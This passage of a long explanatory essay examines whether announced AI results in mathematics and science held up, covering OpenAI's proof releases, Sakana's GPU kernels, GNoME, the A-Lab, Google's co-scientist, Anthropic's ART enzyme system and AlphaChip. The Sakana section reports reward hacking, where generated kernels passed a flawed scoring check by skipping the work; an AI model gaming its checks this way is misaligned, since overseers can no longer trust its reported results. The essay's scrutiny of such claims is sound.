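Here δ is the spacing of the lattice, u reflects how many numbers of absolute value 1 there are, and v limits how skewed the lattice is. If u exceeds 36v/π, the bracket for distances is larger than the bracket for points. Because both brackets are raised to the power f, the exponent then stays above 1 however large f becomes. The proof also needs infinitely many fields that keep u large while v stays fixed, and work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s provides them.

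Alon and his co-authors calculate that ε can be about 6 × 10^−38. At that value, n^ε does not reach 2 until n has roughly 5 × 10^36 digits, so nobody could find or test this counterexample by drawing points or trying cases on a computer. The proof is the only evidence, so checking the result depended on people who could follow the proof.

The nine mathematicians verified the argument, shortened it and made it somewhat more general. The model had used many prime numbers at one step, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, realised after reading the proof that a single prime was enough. The companion paper calls the model's approach "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. The nine also traced the proof's ingredients to earlier work. One step follows an idea that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already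 built number fields with stronger properties than the proof needs. Other researchers had used similar fields to construct codes and sphere packings. One new element was letting the size of the field grow without limit in this problem.

The mathematicians thought no less of the proof after finding older ideas in it. Noga Alon called the solution "an outstanding achievement" and was surprised that the conjecture was false. Readers could see on the day of the announcement which ideas the model had added and which came from earlier work.

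The theorem needed no correction, and others soon used it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, lists five later papers that the theorem inspired. Bloom co-wrote one of these papers, which shows that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. That conjecture concerns how many different sums and products a set of numbers must produce.

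### August: ten formal proofs and a dispute over credit

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page paper. An internal version of Astra, then its next major model, had found them. The results included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture in operator algebras, and solutions to three of Erdős's problems.

OpenAI had changed its method of checking since May. People at the company used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a formal proof of each argument in Lean. In the announcement, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results. The formal proofs made correctness much easier to ensure, and the results are proved.

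Critics also questioned the novelty of the results and soon found two whose key steps drew on earlier papers. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported both.

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected to OpenAI's sphere-packing result, which improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit into a box in a space of, say, 1,000 dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that the paper presented as its own, but Miller and a collaborator had published it in 2016. He said that OpenAI was disregarding earlier researchers "in a deliberate way" and that the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

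Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge objected to how OpenAI had described the result on non-sofic groups. A group is a set whose elements combine according to certain rules, as rotations of an object do. A group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's paper shows that at least one is not. The paper's key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary".

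Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried their best to credit these ideas in the paper. He blamed the company's publicity, which he said aims to sound impressive and "does not care about being 100 percent accurate". OpenAI had said that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The company could defend this in a narrow sense, because the earlier papers supplied tools but left the main question unanswered. But most readers would take it to mean that the experts were stuck, and Fournier-Facio argued that the two papers show they were not.

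The group theory paper included credit that the announcement left out, whereas the sphere-packing paper lacked proper credit for the proof itself. Neither complaint shows what anyone at OpenAI intended. The model may have reproduced Miller's argument without naming its source, as GPT-5 had done with Alon's bound, and the person preparing the manuscript may not have recognised it. That explanation makes deliberate plagiarism less likely, but it doesn't excuse the company much, since its own researchers had reported the Alon case and so it had good reason to search the literature for each key step.

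OpenAI told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week. By 4 August it had also replaced the announcement's sentence about a decade without progress with the claim that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". The new claim is accurate and still impressive, so the company gave up very little by making the correction. It could probably have arrived at the same wording by messaging a few specialists before publication.

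The page carried no note of the edit, so anyone who read it after 4 August would not learn that the company had first made a stronger claim. By contrast, when Scientific American's editors corrected much smaller errors, in the spelling of Miller's first name and a description of Thom's role, they added a dated note under the article.

Unmarked edits also make other details harder to settle. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post named after the announcement and published the same day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) understood that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each problem. The later page says that the solutions to all ten would cost roughly $2,000 in total, a difference of about a factor of ten. Willison may have misread the page, or OpenAI may have changed the figure along with the other sentence. A record of changes would have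 shown whether the figure was edited.

Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. The company called the ten "a selection" but did not say what it had selected them from.

### October: 722 manuscripts and one sign error

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. They came from an internal model that had also produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for that proof. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, each covering one problem or a family of related results.

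This time OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9 percent, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. Counting only the full solutions, about 234 problems, the success rate is close to 6 percent. Leech and his co-authors still found the achievement extraordinary because these were major open problems, but they noted that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45 percent. The two rates are hard to compare without knowing how difficult each set of problems was.

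Some of the individual results are among the strongest that AI had produced. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver at the edge that narrows higher up the strip. The model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so by symmetry none lies within an eighth of the strip's width of either edge. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8).

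That result came with a formal proof, which has been reproduced in a separate repository. The theorem statement is only nine lines of Lean and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so a specialist can quickly see that the computer checked the right theorem. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not obtained this result by its standard procedure, presumably meaning that it used far more computing than usual. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that much thinking very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

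The release as a whole was less thoroughly checked than this example. About 156 of the 372 problems (42 percent) came with complete formal proofs. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed across the whole collection that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, so a proof can pass even if that statement differs slightly from the original problem.

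OpenAI did warn readers about the rest. The repository's introduction, quoted by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), says that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". This assurance is weaker than the one in August, when the company took responsibility for the correctness of all ten results.

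Some of the issues appeared within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a single sign error, which is a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. The sign can determine whether two terms cancel or add up, so one wrong character can ruin an otherwise careful argument.

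The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others used the construction that the argument was meant to support. Their results were therefore unsupported, even if their own reasoning was correct. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each of the three. Retraction Watch links to one of them, a manuscript dated 18 September about Weil classes, which are special cases of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open question in geometry. OpenAI therefore had that manuscript for 18 days before releasing it, and the flaw came to light less than a day after the release.

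Mathematicians also build on one another's papers, but usually after some time has passed. Someone who wants to use a 2016 theorem in 2019 will probably read its proof, and others will have read it in the meantime. In October a single model wrote both the foundational results and the papers that rely on them, and OpenAI released them all on the same day. Nobody outside the company had checked the foundational results before the model built on them.

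Another of the collection's most important results has the same structure. Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can. One of the October manuscripts, 62 pages long, extends this answer to solutions in fractions. Its argument relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been independently confirmed as of 10 October. If, purely for illustration, each of the three manuscripts had an independent 5 percent chance of a fatal error, the chance that the final result stands would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. By contrast, four papers in the collection cite the result on the zeta function, which a computer has checked.

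OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载"停止与OpenAI合作"倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an outdated citation. The company records such changes in a history file in the repository. On 10 October, Leech and his co-authors still counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs, or about 2.4 percent of the 722 manuscripts. They considered repairs on this scale normal for frontier research.

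Those figures cover only the first four days, and no one could have read 722 research papers closely in that time. The low count may mean either that the manuscripts had few errors or that few people had read them. A fair test would be to thoroughly referee a random sample of the manuscripts without formal proofs and report how many hold up.

The history file is an improvement on the silent edit in August because readers can see which manuscripts OpenAI changed or withdrew, and why. The company had also consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent body in Princeton, and published rules for revising and citing the manuscripts.

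OpenAI disclosed less about how it had obtained the results. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues object that the repository calls these summaries "reasoning traces" when they are compressed accounts written afterwards. Outsiders also could not run the model, which OpenAI said it was working to release responsibly.

### Who should do the checking?

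The October release divided people partly because most of its manuscripts were published before anyone outside the company had read them. The case for publishing such work is that other people can use it immediately. A paper building on the zeta function result had appeared by 10 October, and the unit distance result had led to five papers in little more than two months. If OpenAI had checked all its manuscripts before publishing them, researchers would have unknowingly kept working on problems that already had solutions.

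The people best able to judge a proof are also scattered across the world. A specialist in Weil classes may see the weak point in a manuscript sooner than a general referee hired by OpenAI, and an open repository lets that specialist read it immediately. The sign error came to light quickly, which is some evidence for this argument, though it is unclear from the reports who noticed it. An OpenAI spokesperson described the process as iterative and said the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to fix errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't fix them.

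Mathematicians also post preprints before any review. But they have usually spent months on the paper and have a reputation in a small field to protect, so they have normally done a good deal of private checking first, whereas OpenAI's manuscripts each took a few hours of computing.

The opposing case starts from that difference in effort. First Proof needed thirty experts to referee 39 submissions. At the same rate, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 experts. Even if formal proofs covered 42 percent of the manuscripts, the same share as for the problems, the rest would need about 320 experts. These experts also referee papers for journals and supervise students, and normally nobody pays them to check a company's proofs.

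On 7 October an independent group of professional mathematicians, whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association, criticised the release on these grounds and others. The group said that mathematicians had never asked for the work and that publishing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power, not scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. Terence Tao reposted the group's statement, 金融界 reported. The association exists to protect mathematics from AI, so it would probably have objected to a fully checked release as well. However, someone who welcomes AI mathematics can share its complaint about the volume of work.

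Mathematicians are free to ignore the manuscripts, but some can't do so easily. A doctoral student may have spent two years on one of the 372 problems. If the manuscript is right, the student has lost a thesis topic, and if it is wrong, the problem is still open but a journal may hesitate to accept a solution to something OpenAI says it has already solved. The student can find out only by checking the proof, which may run to a hundred pages and rely on other unchecked manuscripts. A warning that "some" results could have issues is of little use to the student because it doesn't identify them.

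The repository marks which problems have formal proofs, so a reader can choose to trust only those results for now. The student's difficulty remains for the other 58 percent. Fortnow used the labels when he sorted more than 100 of the 372 groups by subject to help researchers in theoretical computer science and related fields find the ones that concerned them.

A warning makes an announcement more honest, but it also weakens the developer's incentive to check first. In the simple model of checking, it reduces L, the loss from exposure, because readers who were told to expect errors are less shocked to find one. Suppose the warning cuts L from 50 to 10 and the other illustrative numbers stay the same. Checking first then costs the developer 2 and saves it only 1, even if outsiders are certain to find the error and the accurate version is just as attractive.

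OpenAI's conduct only partly fits this model. It paid for formal proofs of about 156 problems, which it need not have done if it cared only about publicity, and it promised to add more as it obtained them. It had reason to do this where a computer could do the work cheaply. The manuscripts it left unformalised were presumably the hardest to translate into Lean, and they may also be the hardest for a person to check.

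OpenAI could have published the formally proved results first and listed the remaining problems without claiming to have solved them, so that people working on them knew what was coming. This would have protected readers from most errors of the kind that caused the withdrawals, but it would have delayed more than half of the collection. OpenAI could also have held back any manuscript that relied on another unchecked one. The two dependent papers would then have waited until someone had checked the first, and only one withdrawal would have been necessary. This seems a reasonable minimum, since it would delay the company only briefly and spare readers a chain of papers that could fail together.

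OpenAI could also pay for the checking. In its October announcement it said it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI, with details to follow. This would shift some of the cost of checking back to the company, depending on how much it spends and whether the money goes to the people who referee the proofs or only to those who attend the events. OpenAI also promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases, which addresses the complaints made in August more directly than those made in October. It did not commit to having results checked before it publishes them.

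## Did announced AI discoveries in science and engineering hold up?

Outside mathematics, readers can seldom tell from a paper alone whether its result is right. Someone has to run the code, measure the material or repeat the experiment, and sometimes only the developer has what that requires. Of seven prominent announcements made between 2021 and 2026, one collapsed within a day, and another was still disputed more than three years later. Most of the others have held up at least in part, but the publicity overstated how new the result was or how much of the work the AI had done.

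### Sakana's GPU code

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company with Nvidia among its investors, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips (GPUs), and the small programs that run on it, called kernels, do most of the arithmetic in training an AI model. Sakana said its system could write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models.

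The system used a language model to write many versions of a kernel and a scoring program to run each one, compare its output with the correct answer and time it. The fastest versions that passed became the starting point for the next round, so the results depended on the scoring program.

Sakana had published the kernels, and people who tried them soon found that some slowed their work down. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, concluded that one kernel, supposedly 150 times faster, was really three times slower. He said that one of OpenAI's models had found the bug in 11 seconds. He noticed that Sakana had timed the kernel twice and got very different results, which he thought should have made the team stop and think.

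Sakana explained the problem about a day after its announcement. A memory-handling flaw in the scoring program had let some kernels bypass the correctness check. A kernel that skips the calculation finishes very quickly, so the selection process favoured versions that did no useful work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The company apologised, said it had made the scoring program more robust, and promised to revise its paper.

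Nothing suggests that Sakana knew about the flaw. But specialists have spent years tuning PyTorch's kernels, so a 150-fold improvement should have looked suspicious, and timing a few kernels separately would have taken almost no effort. The company didn't check, even though c was tiny and q was close to one in the simple model of checking, as in the Erdős episode.

### OpenAI's gluon formula

OpenAI's February 2026 announcement in particle physics has fared much better. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, are to interact in a given way. According to textbook arguments, in the simplest kind of calculation the amplitude is zero when one gluon has negative helicity (a type of spin orientation) and all the others have positive helicity. The new preprint shows that it need not be zero when the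 gluons' momenta line up in a special way, and gives a formula for that case.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), the human authors (four physicists and Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI) worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal version of the model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, reached the same formula and proved it.

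A general formula is valuable because the usual method adds one term for every diagram of how the particles could interact. Ordinary gluon amplitudes require 4 diagrams for four gluons, 220 for six and more than ten million for ten.

The authors confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, which calculates the amplitude for many particles from the amplitudes for fewer. If the pattern had broken down at seven gluons, the formula would have failed this test. They also checked the formula against a separate theorem that constrains its behaviour when one particle's energy becomes very small. Any specialist can repeat both checks, and the critics who wrote about the paper accepted the formula.

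4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like*, a blog post by a physicist who once helped to mentor one of the paper's authors, points out that OpenAI had released neither the prompts nor the model's output. The blogger therefore had to guess how much the humans had contributed. On the available evidence, the blogger thought the model's 12-hour run had achieved roughly what an unusually bright student might in a project of several months. The blogger considered it fairly easy to guess the general formula from the simplified cases, and found the most interesting step to be an old-fashioned technique at the start of the proof that the paper's authors were not known for using.

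Physics papers rarely record who had which idea, so the blogger did not think the authors were being deliberately vague. That custom is reasonable when readers want to know about gluons, but OpenAI was publicising the paper as evidence of what its models can do, so readers needed to know how the authors had used them.

Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) credits earlier work by Edward Witten and by Radu Roiban, Marcus Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich with the idea that these amplitudes might not vanish, and says the human physicists chose where to look. Although Anthropic is a competitor, it also called the result genuinely new and said the model had found something the physicists had not.

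According to the same article, OpenAI had tried its models on the First Proof problems that month, and one prompt told the model to "Try using a BSS barrier type argument", a specific technique. A reader who sees only the finished proof would probably credit the model with choosing that technique. One of the gluon authors posted the chat transcript for a later paper on a related problem, so publishing one was feasible.

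### GNoME and the A-Lab

On 29 November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, which it said was equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. *Nature* published the GNoME paper that day, along with one from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory about the A-Lab, where robots make inorganic materials with little human help. The Berkeley team, which had worked with Google DeepMind, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

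Google DeepMind's GNoME uses a neural network to estimate the energy of possible crystals, then runs a slower physics calculation on the promising ones. A compound counts as stable if no combination of other compounds made from the same elements has lower energy. By that test, 2.2 million crystals were stable when compared with those already known, but only about 380,000 were still stable when the researchers also compared the new crystals with one another. The headline used the larger number, although Google DeepMind gave both.

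Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, assessed parts of the list in *Chemistry of Materials* in April 2024. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes them unlikely to be used. They thought the method was promising, but said the entries should be called compounds rather than materials, since a material ought to have some use.

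Google DeepMind stood by the paper and replied that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted structures. The *Nature* paper put the number at 736, about 0.2 percent of the 380,000. These structures are good evidence that the predictions can be right, but weaker evidence about the rest of the list, because the compounds chemists had already made are probably among the easier ones. The dispute is mostly about what counts as a discovery, and neither side has shown what fraction of the listed compounds chemists could make if they seriously tried.

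The A-Lab's claim was easier to test because the compounds physically existed. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, began raising objections on social media within days. In January 2024 he, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues posted a full reanalysis, which the journal *PRX Energy* published that March. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

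The disagreement was about how the A-Lab had identified its products. It shone X-rays through each powder, and software compared the resulting pattern with the one expected from the target compound. Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues found that some of the fits were poor and that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms are disordered. GNoME-style calculations assume that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but two similar metals may share the same positions at random. The disordered compound gives nearly the same X-ray pattern as an ordered one, but without the extra faint peaks.

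Thermodynamics explains why this happens so often. Randomly mixing two metals in a crystal increases its entropy, which lowers its free energy by up to kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. In a furnace at 1,000 °C, that is about 0.08 electronvolts, which can easily outweigh the small energy advantage of the ordered version. The predictions are usually for absolute zero, where this effect disappears.

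Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, and said that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The robots had mixed and heated the powders and produced crystals with little help. However, the claim that the materials were novel depended on the software's X-ray analysis, which was the part of the process that worked least well. A crystallographer could probably have found most of the problems before publication by checking the 41 X-ray patterns by hand.

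### Google's AI co-scientist

On 19 February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini 2.0 model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The next day, the BBC reported that the system had taken two days to solve a problem about antibiotic-resistant bacteria that microbiologists had spent years working on.

The microbiologist was José Penadés of Imperial College London, whose group had worked on the problem for about a decade. It concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles. The same pieces turn up in many species, which is puzzling because a virus that infects bacteria can usually infect only a few. His group had found that these pieces make their own shells and attach tails from various viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a new tail lets it enter a new species.

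The group had not yet published this when Penadés asked Google's system the question, and the system ranked the same explanation first among five. He was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

In March *New Scientist* reported that the system had started closer to the answer than the BBC's account suggested. Google had given it a 2023 paper by the same team, and the paper's title says that these pieces of DNA steal virus tails to spread. The remaining step was to suggest that they could also take tails from viruses that infect other species. Penadés told the magazine that every part of the answer had already been published and that the system had put the parts together.

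The hypothesis was still useful. Penadés said that having it at the start would have saved his group years. But the system produced only a hypothesis in its two days, while his group spent much of the decade on the experiments that established it, so comparing the two periods exaggerates the saving. The test was a good one because the answer was not public, but a single question cannot show how often the system's top-ranked hypothesis is right.

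Laboratory tests have since supported some of its suggestions. The Imperial group's experiments on the virus tails appeared in *Cell* in 2025. At Stanford University, Gary Peltz's group asked the system about liver fibrosis, the scarring that often precedes liver failure. It proposed three types of drug target. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue, while two drugs Peltz had chosen himself did not. One of the drugs that worked, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment.

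Steven O'Reilly, a researcher at the British biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the drugs in Google's liver example were already well known for reducing scarring and that there was nothing new in it. The system could still be useful, since picking the best of many published ideas saves researchers time even if each idea is old. The results come from tissue in a dish, so they don't show whether the drugs would help patients.

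### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic introduced a new biology laboratory and its first result. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its agents had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei called it a "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might turn out to be a new way to edit genes.

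The company named the system ART. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, also has rows of repeats. Its rows store guides that direct a cutting enzyme to its target, and they sit near cas genes, which ART lacks.

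Anthropic's scientists asked agents running its Claude Mythos 5 model to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gives the figures from the company's preprint: 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, and 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed repeats in the raw DNA while following a side path. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

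So far nobody has shown what ART does. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus copies the row of repeats into separate short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8 percent of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. RNAs that abundant probably have some use to the virus, but the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it edits genes.

Some early coverage went further than the evidence. SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026), a digest of a news story, described genes that produce "enzymes that work in a new way". Six days after the announcement, Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) made clear that the function was unknown. It still called the work a major advance because the AI had done it mostly on its own, which made autonomy the most important part of the claim.

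Anthropic's announcement and technical report describe Claude's autonomy differently. According to the announcement, the scientists' only involvement was the initial prompt and the laboratory work. In the technical report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the search ran without human intervention, but in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei said that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Claude therefore seems to have run the search autonomously but worked with humans to turn a candidate into a result.

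Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, quoted by Recul, said that such systems handle "grunt work" well when specialists direct them. He pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are experienced molecular biologists. Their expertise could have affected the outcome through the choice of enzyme family and the wording of the prompt, even if nobody intervened afterwards. In the preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues rely on session transcripts to show that Claude recognised the repeats from the DNA. The transcripts are better evidence than OpenAI offered in February, but they support only the claim about the search.

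The finding's novelty was more disputed. Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

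Mestre had kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account and wondered whether Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it is more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

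It is also plausible that the model found the repeats independently. The sequences were in databases that anyone can search, and if several groups had noticed the repeats, a thorough search would probably find them too. Mestre's dated drafts could show what he knew and when, but not whether any of it reached the model, because only Anthropic can examine its training data.

This differs from the October 2025 dispute over Erdős problems, where the solutions were in print and a better search would have found them. No literature search can find an unpublished dissertation. Credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, so Anthropic's claim to have described ART first stands for now, but the much stronger claim that "nobody had noticed it" appears to be false. Anthropic could have asked a few specialists in these enzymes whether they recognised the pattern. It did show the preprint to Feng Zhang,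 a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, who called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery" itself. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, a widely shared post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that working out what it does is the real discovery. This is partly a matter of definition, since the announcement compared ART with the first sighting of CRISPR's repeats, whose purpose was also unknown at the time. But the comparison also makes ART seem important because CRISPR later proved to be, and ART may turn out to have no practical use.

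Anthropic posted the preprint to the biology server bioRxiv on 11 October. The version of its announcement last modified on 28 October had the same headline and opening claim. As of mid-October, no outside laboratory had reported a test of what ART does.

### AlphaChip

The longest of these disputes is about computer chips. In June 2021 researchers at Google, led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, reported in *Nature* that their AI could produce, in under six hours, a chip floorplan that matched or beat those of human engineers on all the key measures. Engineers could need months for the same task. Google used the method on its own AI chips and later named it AlphaChip.

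A floorplan determines where a chip's large components, mostly blocks of memory, go before software fits millions of tiny ones around them. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time and receives a score at the end:

score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The weights λ and γ set how much crowded wiring and crowded components affect the score. The system first trains on earlier chip blocks (pre-training), then adapts to the new one. Shorter wires generally make a chip faster and more efficient, so the score is used as a substitute for the qualities engineers care about, which take much longer to measure.

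The first doubts came from inside Google, where researcher Satrajit Chatterjee led a paper arguing that simpler methods did as well or better. Google declined to publish it and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. The company told *The New York Times* that the paper had not met its standards and that it had cause to dismiss him. Chatterjee disputed this in court.

Outsiders took longer, because Google had released only part of its code and none of the confidential chip designs from the original comparison. Andrew Kahng, a chip-design specialist at the University of California, San Diego, had written an enthusiastic commentary for *Nature* to accompany the paper. His group rebuilt the missing parts and published its assessment in early 2023. On the group's test designs, a commercial tool and a decades-old technique called simulated annealing generally did better than Google's method. Simulated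 annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and accepts some worse layouts early on to avoid getting stuck.

The group also found that Google's code used information from a commercial tool's initial layout, and that results got worse without it. Google's researchers replied that this step only helped group small components and that they could replace it without losing performance.

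*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023 warning that its performance claims were in question, and retracted Kahng's commentary at his request. A year later the journal ended its investigation and published an addendum in which Google's researchers described their method in more detail. Google also released a pre-trained version of the model. The researchers said *Nature* had found entirely in their favour.

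In November 2024 Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, published a rebuttal. They said that Kahng's group had skipped pre-training, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on designs unlike modern chips. The objection about pre-training is their best, since the 2021 paper presented learning from earlier chips as central to the method. They also criticised Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who had published his own critique, for working at Synopsys, which sells competing software, though Google's researchers have a commercial interest too.

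Google has also said that it used AlphaChip to lay out 10 blocks in one generation of its AI chips and 25 in a later one, with wires on average 3.2 and 6.2 percent shorter, respectively, than in its engineers' versions. This is good evidence that the layouts work, because Google would not risk a very expensive chip on a method that failed. It doesn't show whether simulated annealing or a commercial tool would have done as well, which is what the critics dispute.

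Outsiders have raised serious doubts about whether AlphaChip beats the alternatives, but no one has proven that it doesn't. Google holds most of the evidence that could resolve those doubts.

### Why some problems took days to find and others took years

The time it took critics to publish a detailed objection varied from a day to almost two years.

| Announcement | Time to a detailed outside objection | What the critics could use |
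|---|---|---|
| Sakana's GPU code | About a day | The kernels themselves |
| Anthropic's ART | Four days | Their own unpublished work |
| AI co-scientist | About a month | The team's 2023 paper |
| A-Lab | Under two months | The X-ray data |
| GNoME | Just over four months | The released list of crystals |
| AlphaChip | About 20 months | Part of the code |

Neither prominence nor peer review explains the differences. All of these announcements attracted wide attention, the three slowest cases had passed peer review at *Nature*, and the enzyme paper by Kim and colleagues had passed it at a sister journal.

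Access to code or data explains more of the difference in how easily outsiders could check these claims. Anyone with a suitable GPU could time Sakana's kernels, and a crystallographer could examine the A-Lab's X-ray patterns without making the compounds. Kahng's group had to reconstruct software before it could test Google's method, and Google could then reply that the reconstruction did not match the original.

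Some claims are also easier to refute than others. A single test showing that a kernel runs three times slower refutes a claim that it runs 150 times faster. Whether a system beats human engineers depends on which engineers, which chips and how much computing each side uses, so a developer can answer an unfavourable result by saying that the critics tested the wrong thing. The developer is sometimes right, and may be right about pre-training, but finding out takes another round of experiments.

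A quick correction doesn't necessarily mean the developer was careless. Sakana made an embarrassing mistake, but it also published the material that exposed it. In the simple model of checking, releasing code raises q, the chance that outsiders catch an error, which gives the developer more reason to check beforehand. Keeping code and data private weakens that incentive, and readers may mistake the resulting lack of objections for confirmation.

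Extra time would not have helped resolve complaints about how much of the work the AI did. Physicists can recheck the gluon formula at any time, but they cannot recover a prompt that OpenAI has not published. Developers already have records such as prompts when they announce a result, and releasing them would usually cost far less than repeating an experiment.

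## Do product demonstrations and self-reported scores hold up?

A product demonstration can mislead viewers even if every frame is genuine, because the developer may have edited it, chosen the best of many attempts, or not disclosed help that people gave the system. Self-reported scores also depend on test conditions that the developer chooses, even though they look more objective.

### Editing: Google's Gemini video

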